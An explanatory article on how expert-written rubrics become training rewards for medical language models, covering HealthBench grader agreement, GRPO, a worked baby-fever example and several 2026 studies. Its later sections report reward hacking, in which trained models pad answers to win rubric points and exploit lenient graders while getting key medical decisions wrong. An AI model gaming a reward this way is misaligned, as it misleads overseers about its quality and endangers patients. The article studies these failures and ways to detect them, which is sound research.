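Low confidence seems to be a poor guide to which ratings an expert should check again. The human raters' low-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.27 on average and their medium-confidence ratings by 0.32, although the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. An expert with limited time would probably do better to watch the agents that the vision model rates highest, with the force and speed readings beside the video.

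## How do experts' written criteria become rewards for training language models?

Developers often score a language model's medical advice with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, because no simulator can measure whether the advice is good. An expert weights each criterion, a second language model (the grader) checks the answer against it, and the weighted total is the reward. Training on rubrics usually raises scores on similar criteria. In medicine, it has also made some models' answers worse in ways the rubrics missed.

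### Four criteria for a baby's fever

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The table gives four invented criteria and three possible answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby now | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
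| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −4 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that hold, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion i as met and 0 otherwise. Each number looks sensible on its own, but together they give answer A, the safest of the three, the lowest reward. Knox's crashing car example has the same problem.

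A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It then makes an answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For the three answers above, this gives −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07, so training would push the model away from A and towards C.

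The algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that a model with a 10% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. A rubric gives partial credit, so failed attempts usually still get different rewards.

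### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to evaluate how well language models handle health conversations, but researchers have since trained models on parts of it. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten per conversation. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to more than one, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

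OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, which cover 29,511 combinations of an answer and a consensus criterion. For each combination, two to five physicians each decided whether the answer met the criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against their verdicts. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

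*MeditronFO* (2026) scores each physician against the others who judged the same case and gets 0.672, so the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. This is a modest standard, because physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. If they had answered at random but said "met" as often as they actually did, pairs of them would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that whether physicians disagree depends mostly on the individual case. Differences in how strict physicians are explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving experts fuller cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since these gaps explain about 3% of the variation.

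Experts may also list more criteria than their own answers would meet. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians answered 285 Chinese medical cases, and other physicians graded the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met ten on average. A model rewarded for meeting all 30 may learn to write answers unlike any physician's.

### Do experts write better criteria than models?

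Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Expert criteria were too scarce for their 20,000 medical questions, so they had a language model write an average of 7.5 criteria per question from a reference answer. They used these rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with a model rewarded by a grader's 1-to-10 rating of each answer. The rubric-trained model scored higher on HealthBench, a relative improvement of up to 31%.

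They also compared human and model criteria directly, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, without criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

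In the last three rows, the grader read all the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of a weighted sum. The gap between the last two rows is small and could be due to chance. The model-written criteria scored almost four points lower without the reference answer, so a good example answer can apparently supply much of the knowledge that an expert would put into a list.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that grader accepts. The same method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms, and that gain is harder to explain this way.

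Expert criteria have a much larger advantage when graders use them to choose between two finished answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best graders were right less than 60% of the time with criteria they had written themselves and about 85% of the time with human-written criteria. On safety questions, accuracy rose from 25–30% to more than 90% because the human-written criteria specified when a model should refuse. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes model-written criteria as generally sensible but generic and under-specified.

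Experts can also contribute without writing the criteria themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents a method that searches for criteria on which expert writing scores far above a model's, then trains the model on them. The paper reports large gains in academic writing, stories and Wikipedia sections, but acknowledges that the learned criteria may be biased towards its own model.

### A simulated user and a simulated expert

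In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) combined rewards from a non-expert user and an expert. They trained a model to interview a user about a website before another model wrote its specification. The user picked or ranked options and could reply "don't care" or "don't know".

The user's reward was a penalty equal to the share of "don't care" replies. The expert's reward depended on how many of the user's hidden requirements the specification met, plus credit for useful stages of the interview.

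During training, one language model played the user and another played the expert, using criteria that a model had written. About 71% of the time, the simulated user gave the answer that human annotators had agreed on. One hired non-expert tried the interview system on ten cases, but the interviewer was GPT-5, not the trained model.

When GPT-5 wrote the final specifications, they met 62% of the requirements before reinforcement learning, 63% after training on the user's reward and 66% after training on both. The study shows that the two signals can work together in simulation, but not that real users would say "don't care" for the same reasons or that a real expert would approve of the specifications.

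### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with weighted sums of medical criteria as rewards. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

After training, the model's answers were four times as long. In one emergency, its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and still failed both consensus criteria. A language model did this scoring, not clinicians, but two graders that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

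The researchers attribute the problem to adding up the scores for individual criteria. The model can make up for missing a hard criterion, such as judging urgency correctly, by meeting easy ones, such as including a reminder to drink water. They therefore put criteria into groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group might contain seeing a doctor and avoiding ibuprofen, with a weight of 5 + 4 = 9. The other would contain the warning signs and the temperature advice, with a weight of 7. Answer A then gets 9/16 = 0.56, while B and C get 7/16 = 0.44, so the safest answer ranks first.

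Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the consensus score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference, so length alone wasn't the problem. The problem doesn't affect every subject, since both graders preferred the trained model almost every time in writing tasks.

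The choice of criteria also matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with a strong grader. Three leading language models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They rated the trained model's answers better on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's better on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

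About 90% of the weight in these model-written rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, compared with 76% in physicians' HealthBench criteria. Adding penalties would reduce this imbalance but would not necessarily improve the trained model. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written penalties left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. A penalty helps only if it targets a mistake the model makes, and an expert who has read the model's answers is well placed to identify one.

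### Errors that no criterion covers

Even a careful expert can't list every possible mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of model answers, then graded the original and altered versions with the benchmark's criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample, and in about 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

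The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half, HealthBench's criteria favoured the original answer 60% of the time. A result of 50% would mean the criteria couldn't detect the errors at all. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to detect, although clinicians agreed that these errors mattered. A criterion may cover whether the answer recommends paracetamol but not the dose.

Farrow and colleagues then took the pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally and checked their claims against search results. This check flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. Using this check as a reward might teach a model to avoid true statements that are hard to look up.

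### When the grader is wrong

Graders also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. In the fever example, a careless grader might accept "keep a close eye on the baby" as a list of warning signs. To measure how training exploits such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the model had just started getting credit for at each stage and had three stronger graders check whether its answers met them.

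With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% later. With a better grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Three kinds of mistakes were about equally common: accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, assuming something the answer never stated, and accepting a related topic instead of the specific point.

The weak grader's reward kept rising throughout training, so it couldn't show when to stop. On HealthBench, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stopped rising, the stronger graders' scores had usually stopped improving too.

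### Checking a rubric before training

Developers can compute a measure very close to an alignment score by counting how often a rubric gives the higher score to the answer an expert preferred. Gunjal and colleagues did this with about 3,000 HealthBench questions, pairing an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered one. Criteria based on reference answers scored the approved answer higher more often than criteria written without them, and also produced a better model when used in training. This result is encouraging, but the study compared only two kinds of rubric, and altered answers may be easier to reject than answers a model writes.

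Bansal and colleagues make such a check a formal step before training. Their model rewrites questions to find better documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their verdicts, and the explanations become four weighted criteria. The developers then test whether the grader's scores match the experts' verdicts and rank good rewrites above bad ones. The test uses the same sample of rewrites that produced the criteria, so it may make the criteria look better than they are.

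The right document appeared in the top three results for 74.0% of questions when the reward included the rubric, and for 71.9% when it used only the automatic part. Leaving the question unchanged also gave 71.9%. The experiments used a public set of general-knowledge questions, although the method is meant for specialist fields such as finance. They didn't include a rubric that had failed the check, so they can't show whether checking led to a better choice of rubric.

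*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to check a reward without expert preferences. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under a weighted sum, naming a concrete item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer who saw those numbers could predict the long, unfocused answers that training produces. But the researchers chose edits that mirror what trained models do, and a developer with a new task would have to guess which edits to try.

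The closest evidence that feedback helps people write rubrics comes from *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026). In an experiment with 36 people, a tool that scored a draft rubric, explained the score and suggested changes led to better rubrics than simpler tools did. These rubrics were for giving feedback on writing, and nobody trained a model on them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the explanations and suggestions.

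No study described here tests whether developers who see an agreement score choose a rubric that trains a better model. The score would also need updating during training, because the model's answers change. An expert who compares the untrained model's answers never sees an 11,000-character reply about a fever, so developers can't learn from those comparisons that the rubric rewards such a reply. Developers could pause after a short training run, ask the expert to compare the new answers with the old ones, and recalculate the score before continuing.
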